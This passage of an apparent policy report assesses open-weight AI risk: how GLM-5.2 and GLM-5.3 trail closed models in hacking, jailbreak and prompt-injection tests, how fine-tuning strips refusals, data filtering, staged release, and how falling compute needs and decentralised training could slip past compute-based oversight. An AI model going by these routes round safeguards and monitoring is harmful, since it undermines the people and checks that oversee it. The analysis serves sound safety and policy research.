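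A model that is cheap to use may still need expensive equipment. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it on data-centre chips. Most people would have to rent such machines or pay a hosting company. Models small enough to run on a good home graphics card come later, but Epoch found in August 2025 that they match frontier models within a year.

### How much distillation explains

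Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, spares a developer much of the work of learning how to produce good answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

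In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These are opinions from people with different loyalties, and none is backed by a measurement.

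GLM-5.3 is some evidence for the more modest view. Z.AI made it entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The company trained the model on a large and varied set of tasks, and an automatic grader rewarded successful attempts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the training included hacking tasks in controlled environments. This kind of training doesn't need a stronger model's answers, because the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. Z.AI did use AI agents to build many of the tasks, so an outside model could still have helped indirectly.

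The limited access to Mythos Preview is another reason for doubt. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so it would have been hard for Z.AI to collect its answers in bulk. Z.AI still reported almost the same ExploitBench score four months later. It could have trained on answers from other closed models that were open to anyone by then, but developers had put filters against hacking on those models.

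Those filters might explain why Kimi K3 trails so badly at building exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, as a possible reason. If a closed model writes ordinary software for everybody but refuses to build attacks, the developer will collect many examples of programming and very few of the most dangerous work. This would fit Kimi K3's results, which were good on many tasks and poor on the hardest exploits, but a shortage of training in hacking would fit them equally well.

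Distillation therefore explains the short lag in general ability better than it explains the jump in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Tighter control of customer accounts might slow the general catch-up, but it would do less against a company that has a strong open-weight model, many practice tasks and a way to check the results.

### What a few months are worth

Measurements so far mostly support the first of the five assumptions behind present oversight, that dangerous capabilities appear first at a few known developers. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models in its tests have always been closed. Distillation even helps preserve this order, because nobody can copy a model's answers before the model exists. GLM-5.3's small lead on CyberGym is an exception, but the result comes from Z.AI's own tests and measures the ability to find software flaws,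 which defenders also need.

The companies' plans depend on more than a leading company reaching a capability first. Its tests can warn the world that the capability is coming, but they don't oblige the next company to act on the warning. Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek are well known, but none of them was among the twelve companies with a safety policy on METR's list.

The warning time may also be shorter than an average lag suggests. Z.AI more than doubled its ExploitBench score in about two months without training a new base model, and it had not set out to improve that skill so much. A government that concluded from Kimi K3 in July that open-weight models were far behind on serious exploits would have had to reconsider in August.

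The fifth assumption was that the leaders' head start is long enough to be useful. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software with Mythos Preview. Somebody then has to write a fix for each weakness, and users have to install it. A head start of four to seven months is enough for a company that updates its product every week, but it may be too short for a hospital or a water company with old equipment that it can rarely switch off.

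Defenders have much less time once a security fix is public. Open-source projects often publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone who studies it may be able to work out the flaw. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. It produced a working attack on each of six recent releases, in less than two days and for about $1,000 of computing per release. This used to take considerable expertise or special access to a closed model.

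The price understates how hard the experiment was. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and trials, and a similar effort against Chrome failed. The attacks on the latest versions also required another flaw, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has since fixed. Even so, software companies should now deliver a fix within hours or days of publishing it. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and warn that even weekly updates might be too slow.

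These estimates don't transfer directly to other dangers. AISI cautions that its results don't cover abilities outside hacking, and most of the other estimates concern general ability. A health agency, for example, can't assume that open-weight models trail by the same four to seven months in the abilities it worries about.

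## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

A capability lag gives defenders a rough idea of when an open-weight model will be able to carry out an attack, but not whether it will help. Researchers test whether the model refuses dangerous requests as released, whether it still refuses after someone retrains it, and whether it ever learned the dangerous material. The results can differ greatly for the same model. A model that refuses every dangerous request on the day of its release may help anyone a week later if someone has retrained it. Removing all of a model's refusals doesn't enable it to explain dangerous biology it never learned.

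### Refusals in the released model

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both medical and weapons uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

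CAISI got a more mixed result in July 2026. It sent GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its refusals. CAISI then gave it 10 attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

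The wording of the tasks probably explains most of the difference. A request to build an attack looks like ordinary security research unless the requester states a malicious purpose, so CAISI included one in its 30 requests. SaferAI's hacking result resembles CAISI's result on ExploitBench, where the tasks included no stated malicious purpose. Real attackers have no reason to state one either, so the ExploitBench result is better evidence of how much protection GLM-5.2 offers in practice.

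The biology results are harder to reconcile, because SaferAI saw no refusals and CAISI saw some. The two groups may have asked different questions. The set-up can also matter. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warns that a model reached through a company's service may behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards.

In its comparison with American models, CAISI tested those models as the public uses them, with the developers' classifiers switched on, whereas GLM-5.2 had only the refusals trained into it. The gap matters to anyone choosing which model to misuse, but it doesn't prove that Z.AI trained its model less carefully. The biology test also scored only how fully a model answered, not whether the answer was correct.

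Open-weight models can do well on some safety tests. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails and documents it was working on, and none of the publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks tailored to it, though not as long as the American closed models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a tracker published in December, in which open-weight models fared worst when acting as autonomous agents.

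Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web notes that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch their models, while Z.AI can't patch downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

### Refusals after retraining

CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so it calls its findings a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. By 2023, researchers had shown that a small number of training examples could undo a model's safety training, and Tse and colleagues conclude that a few steps of fine-tuning are often still enough.

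Developers and academics have since proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, but these often prove weaker than reported when others test them. A review cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defence outsiders had tested held for only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues themselves found an effective way to remove refusals from all 21 open-weight models in their main test, including five with added defences, while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

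GLM-5.2 never refused the ExploitBench tasks, so an attacker who wants help with them wouldn't need to remove its safeguards. Removal matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refuses at least some questions, and for models with stronger safety training.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who never change a model's weights to organisations with the resources of a developer. Few people can modify the largest models, but those who can may share the modified versions with everyone else. An ordinary user still needs hardware that can run them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum for running that model and calls the hardware requirement brutal, though users can rent a machine instead.

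If refusals can be removed this easily, a developer learns little about the risk of publishing a model by testing it only as released. Tse and colleagues recommend a worst-case test instead, in which the developer attacks its own model and then tests it.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

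OpenAI then compared the modified gpt-oss with its own and other companies' models. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level in both fields. So even a version trained for harm appeared to fall below the level at which OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have increased biological capability slightly, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

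The test was demanding in that the people attacking gpt-oss worked for its developer, OpenAI, and had a frontier developer's equipment and expertise, which few criminals could match. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and it looked at only two kinds of danger.

A worst-case test also uses only the training methods available at the time, while the weights stay available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Later training can add a lot of capability. Z.AI fine-tuned GLM-5.2 to produce GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Z.AI had the resources of a major developer, but it was not trying to find the worst its model could do. A team with that goal and the methods of 2027 might get considerably more out of the same weights.

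### Marginal risk and a moving comparison

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to judge whether the model was dangerous at all, since o3 was below a fixed risk threshold. It also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to judge marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do.

Both comparisons change as other models improve. As freely available models get better, any given release adds less. An attacker who can already use GLM-5.3 would probably gain almost no hacking ability from gpt-oss today. But the comparison with closed models becomes less reassuring. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring because OpenAI considered o3 safe enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that closed developers have since reported that their models are approaching critical risk thresholds. A model six months behind one of those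 can still be dangerous.

A closed model that won't help attackers is also a poor measure of what they already have. Suppose a new open-weight model is exactly as good at hacking as a closed model whose filters block nearly all hacking requests. The capability already exists, but most attackers can use it only once someone publishes the open-weight model. The fair baseline is the capability attackers can already get without safeguards, including from closed models with known jailbreaks.

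Another weakness of marginal risk is that small increases add up when developers assess one release at a time. If the best downloadable model scored 40 on a test of dangerous ability, a company could publish one that scored 42 and argue, correctly, that it added little. After nine more releases that each added two points, attackers would have a model that scored 60, although no single step looked important. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change should alter the threshold for release.

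They still base much of the testing effort on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Under their proposal, an open-weight model that exceeds the frontier gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level gets standard tests, and one well below it gets lighter treatment. Lighter treatment saves work on harmless models, but it would be a mistake if the frontier were so dangerous that a model well below it was dangerous too. The scheme depends on fixed limits elsewhere in the framework to catch such a model.

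### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Some safeguards keep a model from knowing about a subject, so they don't depend on the model refusing requests. One method is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose a particular body of knowledge. Unlearning has mostly failed so far. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to obscure knowledge without removing it, and that researchers have broken leading methods with as few as ten training examples. Even when unlearning works, a capable model can use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt.

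Filtering acts earlier, by removing dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model is never trained on it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. An attacker must find the missing material and train the model on it, rather than just reactivate a skill the model already has.

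One of those experiments, by O'Brien and colleagues, used a multi-stage filter that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. It removed a good deal of harmless text along with the dangerous material, which makes the model less useful to biologists and doctors. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, so a developer can remove a passage without discarding the whole document. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in the larger ones.

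In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second safeguard. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting medical text, the reverse of ordinary training. They then measured how much retraining on PubMed, a large collection of medical research, would restore the knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much PubMed text as a model protected by filtering alone before it predicted medical writing as well as an unfiltered model.

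Whether a factor of 20 is a serious obstacle depends on how much computation the attacker needed to begin with. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If an attacker needed a billion tokens to undo filtering in a model of this size, a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about four hours. A factor of 20 would raise that to three and a half days. In a model 100 times larger, the same 20 billion tokens would take one chip almost a year, or 32 chips about 11 days. That would stop a casual user but not a well-funded group. Finding the text could be harder than getting the computing power, because detailed material on weapons is scarce, whereas anyone can download millions of medical papers.

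*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's researchers found a version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. The paper suggests, from the evidence so far, that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. Its protection seems less durable when it targets a niche scientific topic or a simple tendency, such as producing toxic text.

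Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter because the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps heavily with what a programmer needs to write secure software. The paper lists this problem as an open question. Another possible difficulty is that much of GLM-5.3's improvement came after pretraining, from practice on automatically graded tasks. With that kind of practice, a model that writes excellent code could learn to hack even if its developer had removed every hacking manual from the pretraining data.

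Web access also weakens filtering. A model that knows no dangerous biology but reads research papers very well may be able to use a document that an attacker supplies. The attacker must first find the right document, so filtering still protects against people who don't know what to look for. The same limits apply to filters on models trained directly on biological sequences, and the durability of those filters remains largely untested.

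### Releasing a model in stages

If a developer can't make a dangerous model safe to publish, it can choose who gets it first. Özcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety, with restricted access for models with a credible risk of misuse. The options range from a closed service, through access for approved researchers, to weights that anyone can download.

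Z.AI tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that when Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. Selected security partners evaluated the model before the weights came out on 28 August.

The delay added about half a month to the roughly four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and this extra time helps only defenders who can fix flaws in days. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A permanent restriction lets the developer control who has access, but the model never becomes fully open.

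Z.AI also attached a condition to the licence. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that anyone may run, fine-tune and make money from the model, but that an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies, through which many people use open-weight models, but not small hosting companies or people who run the weights privately. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it.

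Filtering could make staged release more durable. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train two models from scratch, since it could teach the filtered one the missing material fairly efficiently, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. The same arrangement could suit an open-weight developer if the filter worked and the developer published only the filtered version and kept the other secure.

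### A wider margin of safety

The risk framework by Tse and colleagues is a procedure for deciding whether to publish, based on much of this evidence. Its central rule is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. A closed developer can judge the system as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place, while an open-weight developer should judge the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights through fine-tuning.

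Suppose that a score of 70 on some test marks a serious danger, and that a skilled team could fine-tune a model to score 15 points higher. A closed model that scores 60 would be safe by this measure if its developer controls who can fine-tune it. An open-weight model would have to score below 55, because somebody could raise a score of 60 to 75, and lower still to allow for better training methods in future. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ by 30 points on ExploitBench, which suggests that a 15-point margin could be far too small on tests of hacking.

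The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision on release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for its field, such as biology or hacking | Suspend or postpone release |

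The condition for the green zone is demanding, and it fits the experimental evidence well, because refusals that others can remove don't count toward meeting it. The yellow zone is less clear, because restrictions make a risk tolerable only while they last. A staged release that ends with everyone able to download the weights therefore makes sense only if tests along the way qualify the model for the green zone. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI's published scores describe the model as it shipped, so they don't establish whether a maliciously fine-tuned version would also be acceptable.

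The framework gives no figure for the margin. Developers are asked to weigh together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because of the last factor, the same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't, although both would receive it on the same day. Two honest reviewers could easily put one model in different zones, and a company that wants to publish will be tempted to choose the more lenient assessment.

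Tse and colleagues also leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Barnett would presumably disagree, since he lists the release of models that can survive on their own among the changes governments could almost never reverse.

### From small models to large ones

Most experiments on durable safeguards use models far smaller than the ones that worry governments. Glarou and Jaggi's main result comes from a model with one billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion, while GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion. Training a model of that size several times, with and without a filter, would cost more than a university can spend.

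Experiments on small models are better evidence that a safeguard will fail on a larger model than that it will hold. If a few steps of retraining remove the refusals from every small model that researchers try, a large model with the same kind of training probably has the same weakness, even if exploiting it takes more equipment. A defence that holds on a small model has survived only the attacks that its inventors tried, and a frontier model may differ from the small one in important ways. Outsiders have broken published defences before, which is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

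The evidence is mixed on whether safeguards work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found filtering more effective in larger models, and Glarou and Jaggi found that, for the same level of protection, suppression did less damage to other knowledge as models grew. Both results are encouraging, but they cover a small part of the range of model sizes. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so they might pick up more from a few documents that slip through a filter. They are also better at working out facts from scattered hints and at using information in a prompt. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, tests on small models understate what somebody gains by removing the safeguards from a large one.

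This evidence undermines two of the assumptions behind present oversight. The second assumption, that the developer keeps control after release, fails once the weights are public, and staged release only delays this. The third, that safeguards last, is false for trained-in refusals in every open-weight model that Hossain and colleagues tested. It may hold better for data filtering in biology, where a developer can remove most of the material on a subject and an attacker would struggle to replace it. Nobody has yet shown that filtering works for hacking at the scale of a frontier model, and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in hacking.

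## Projections for training outside large data centres

When a model's safeguards won't survive release, a government can still try to act while the developer is training the model, but it has to find the training run first. The fourth assumption behind present oversight is that dangerous training needs large, visible computing sites. This is clearly true for the most advanced models, but the assumption is much weaker for abilities that frontier models already have. Better methods reduce the computing needed to reproduce those abilities, and developers are learning to train one model on machines in different places. Most of the evidence about how soon this will matter consists of projections, and a modest change in the assumed growth rate can shift the projected date by years.

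### Why frontier training is easy to see

A model learns from text in batches. After each batch, the training program calculates how to adjust the weights to make the model predict that text a little better. A single chip would need thousands of years for a frontier run, so developers divide each batch among thousands of chips, which must combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second. Every extra cable and switch adds a delay, so developers pack the chips closely together.

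Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, enough to supply about 80,000 households. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says computing is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because inspectors can detect it, governments can restrict access to the chips, and it can be measured in FLOP. Cloud companies already record each customer's usage for billing. Programs that look for patterns in power and network use have identified AI training with 95% accuracy.

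Those programs worked with customers who weren't trying to hide anything. Power readings alone aren't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for such a method. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own reports of how much computing they used.

### How fast the requirement falls

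Algorithmic progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms, which is why Anson Ho prefers to call it software progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Suppose the computing required for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. A model that needs *C* operations today will then need *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years, and it will drop below a limit *L* when

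*t* = ln(*C* / *L*) / ln(*g*).

California's law begins to apply at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and the treaty that MIRI drafted would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be trained within the treaty's limit after ln(100) / ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Years to 10^25 FLOP (European threshold) | Years to 10^24 FLOP (treaty ban) | Years to 5 × 10^22 FLOP (16 chips for three months) |
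| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The treaty limits an unmonitored site to 16 H100 chips. At the slowest rate, it would be almost seven years before somebody could train the model on that many chips in three months. At the fastest rate, it would be less than two years, and the ban could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

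### Where the range of 3 to 60 comes from

Barnett took both ends of the range from earlier studies, which measured different things. The low figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covered only pretraining and, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. Researchers later updated the data and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64.

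The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who also worked on the treaty, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements made after pretraining. For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with less computing than any before them and drew a line through them. The slopes varied widely between levels. Their median was 16 times a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60. He forecast 20 times a year for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

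Ho attributes the spread mainly to a shortage of good data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a benchmark becomes useless for comparisons over long periods once most models do well on it. With so few models to compare, one odd pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 240 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made similar direct comparisons and got yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. It describes the method as quite unreliable.

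The more elaborate statistical methods have a different weakness, which is that they depend on simplifying assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times too fast, and Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating.

Distillation also raises some estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but somebody had to train the larger model first. A reader of the full post on catch-up progress thought it was reasonable to estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but that this overestimated algorithmic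 progress.

For oversight, the cost of reaching a given score may be more useful, because a small group benefits equally whether its savings come from a new algorithm or from training on a stronger model's answers (distillation). But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so the higher estimates are more relevant to reproducing a known capability than to inventing a new one.

Ho's best guess is that the requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, had no newer estimate in late November 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2 to 6. With Ho's interval, the model in the table would fall below the treaty's ban after 1.2 to 6.6 years. That range is too wide for a government to plan around a single date, but in almost every estimate the requirement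 at least halves each year.

### Whether small runs gain as much

The formula assumes that a better method helps every training run by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that large runs gain much more. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM (an older design for language models) when trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continued up to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. At around 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20, less than hardware improved over the same period.

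If this pattern holds, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall more slowly as it shrank, and the last column of the table would be too pessimistic. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for frontier models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test the effect of better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. Even if the compute needed to train the model fell by a steady factor of 2.2 a year, the rate the paper's results imply at 10^23 FLOP, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in just under six years.

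Restrictions could also change the direction of research. Developers with plenty of computing have little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a long-term limit on computing might lead people to develop algorithms that use small runs more effectively, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap on large runs might therefore encourage research that makes the cap less effective.

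### A large model from eleven racks

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, gives a more concrete idea of what a small organisation can now train. It publishes its code, data and mistakes during training. In August 2026 it started training a 535-billion-parameter model on chips paid for by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this the largest open training run in history and gives 1 December as the expected end of pretraining.

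Marin's model has many specialised parts and uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for any one token, which greatly reduces the computing needed. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the training compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, over roughly three months on 11 NVIDIA racks of 72 chips each. In a study of very large data centres, Epoch AI assumed that 10 gigawatts would power about 51,000 such racks and that each rack would cost around $3 million. At those rates, Marin's 11 racks would need about 2 megawatts and cost about $33 million.

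This run would exceed the proposed treaty's compute limit almost threefold, yet it uses about a fiftieth of the power that Kryś and colleagues gave as a minimum for the largest runs. It is also well below the European and Californian thresholds. Marin works openly, and a model of this size may be far from dangerous. But a 2-megawatt site is much harder to identify than a 100-megawatt one, and a university project with a generous donor could afford a run of this size.

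### Training over longer distances

Some developers already train across several sites. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training when one organisation coordinates the work, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. They reserve the term decentralised training for runs where many contributors supply the machines and nobody has central control.

Splitting a large company's training run across several sites does little to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a company that links 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and training would take at most 5% longer. Each site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, and the company would need permits to lay cable across several states. Epoch expects companies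 to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them.

Ordinary internet connections are far slower than dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training a 671-billion-parameter model on machines that upload at 60 megabits a second, a typical home speed. Sending one set of adjustments to the parameters would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 sets, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

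Low-communication methods reduce the data sent between sites in two main ways. The first is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change. The copies diverge a little between exchanges, but performance fell only slightly in the original experiments. The second is to send less data each time. A site can round the numbers heavily, or send only the largest changes and keep the rest for a later exchange.

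One recent project exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, which together reduced the traffic about 4,400-fold. Those settings would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch's example to a little over one year, and a connection ten times faster would reduce that to about six weeks.

Google DeepMind has since improved the method for its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in simulations with eight data centres, the improved method needed less than 1 gigabit a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional method. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. In a separate test, models trained the new way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The method can combine older and newer chips in one training run, so companies can keep using chips they might have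 retired.

### The largest decentralised models so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest decentralised training run. The run produced a 72-billion-parameter model, and anyone with suitable equipment could join without asking permission. A program tested whether each contributor's updates improved the model, and used the results to decide whose work to include and reward.

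The table compares the model with two earlier decentralised projects and two conventionally trained models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The computing figures are estimates based on six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Approximate FLOP | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 33% |
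| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 24% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 67% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 66% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 66% |

Covenant-72B shows that a model trained over the internet can match a conventionally trained one that used a similar amount of computing. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the models learned from different data, and LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests. Both conventional models were also old by 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

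Each contributor to the model needed at least eight B200s, expensive data-centre chips that home computers don't have. Clark counts about 20 contributors. Another approach gives each machine only part of the model, so less powerful machines can take part. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports the early stages of a run that trains a 100-billion-parameter model on single, older chips around the world, at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. That figure comes from the developer and doesn't show how good the finished model will be.

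### How far decentralised training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest completed decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind Grok 4. The computing used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

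Epoch doubts that the growth can last that long, because people would have to supply enough machines. It considers two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these examples, Epoch estimates that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. It concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop decentralised training from growing, but that such training won't reach the frontier this decade.

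The precedents are only loosely comparable. Protein simulations split into independent pieces much more easily than training does, and Bitcoin pays people to take part. Yet even the lower of the two figures would exceed the European threshold, and no single site in the network would need to be large.

A decentralised project can match the frontier models of a few years earlier without reaching the current frontier. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, some 200 times less than the 10^26 FLOP model in the earlier example. If decentralised runs grow by only 5 times a year and algorithms improve by 3 times a year, the gap closes by a factor of 15 each year, and a decentralised run could reproduce that model after about two years. If the runs stopped growing, it would take almost five years. This calculation is generous to the outsiders because it assumes that they learn of better methods as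 soon as the leaders do.

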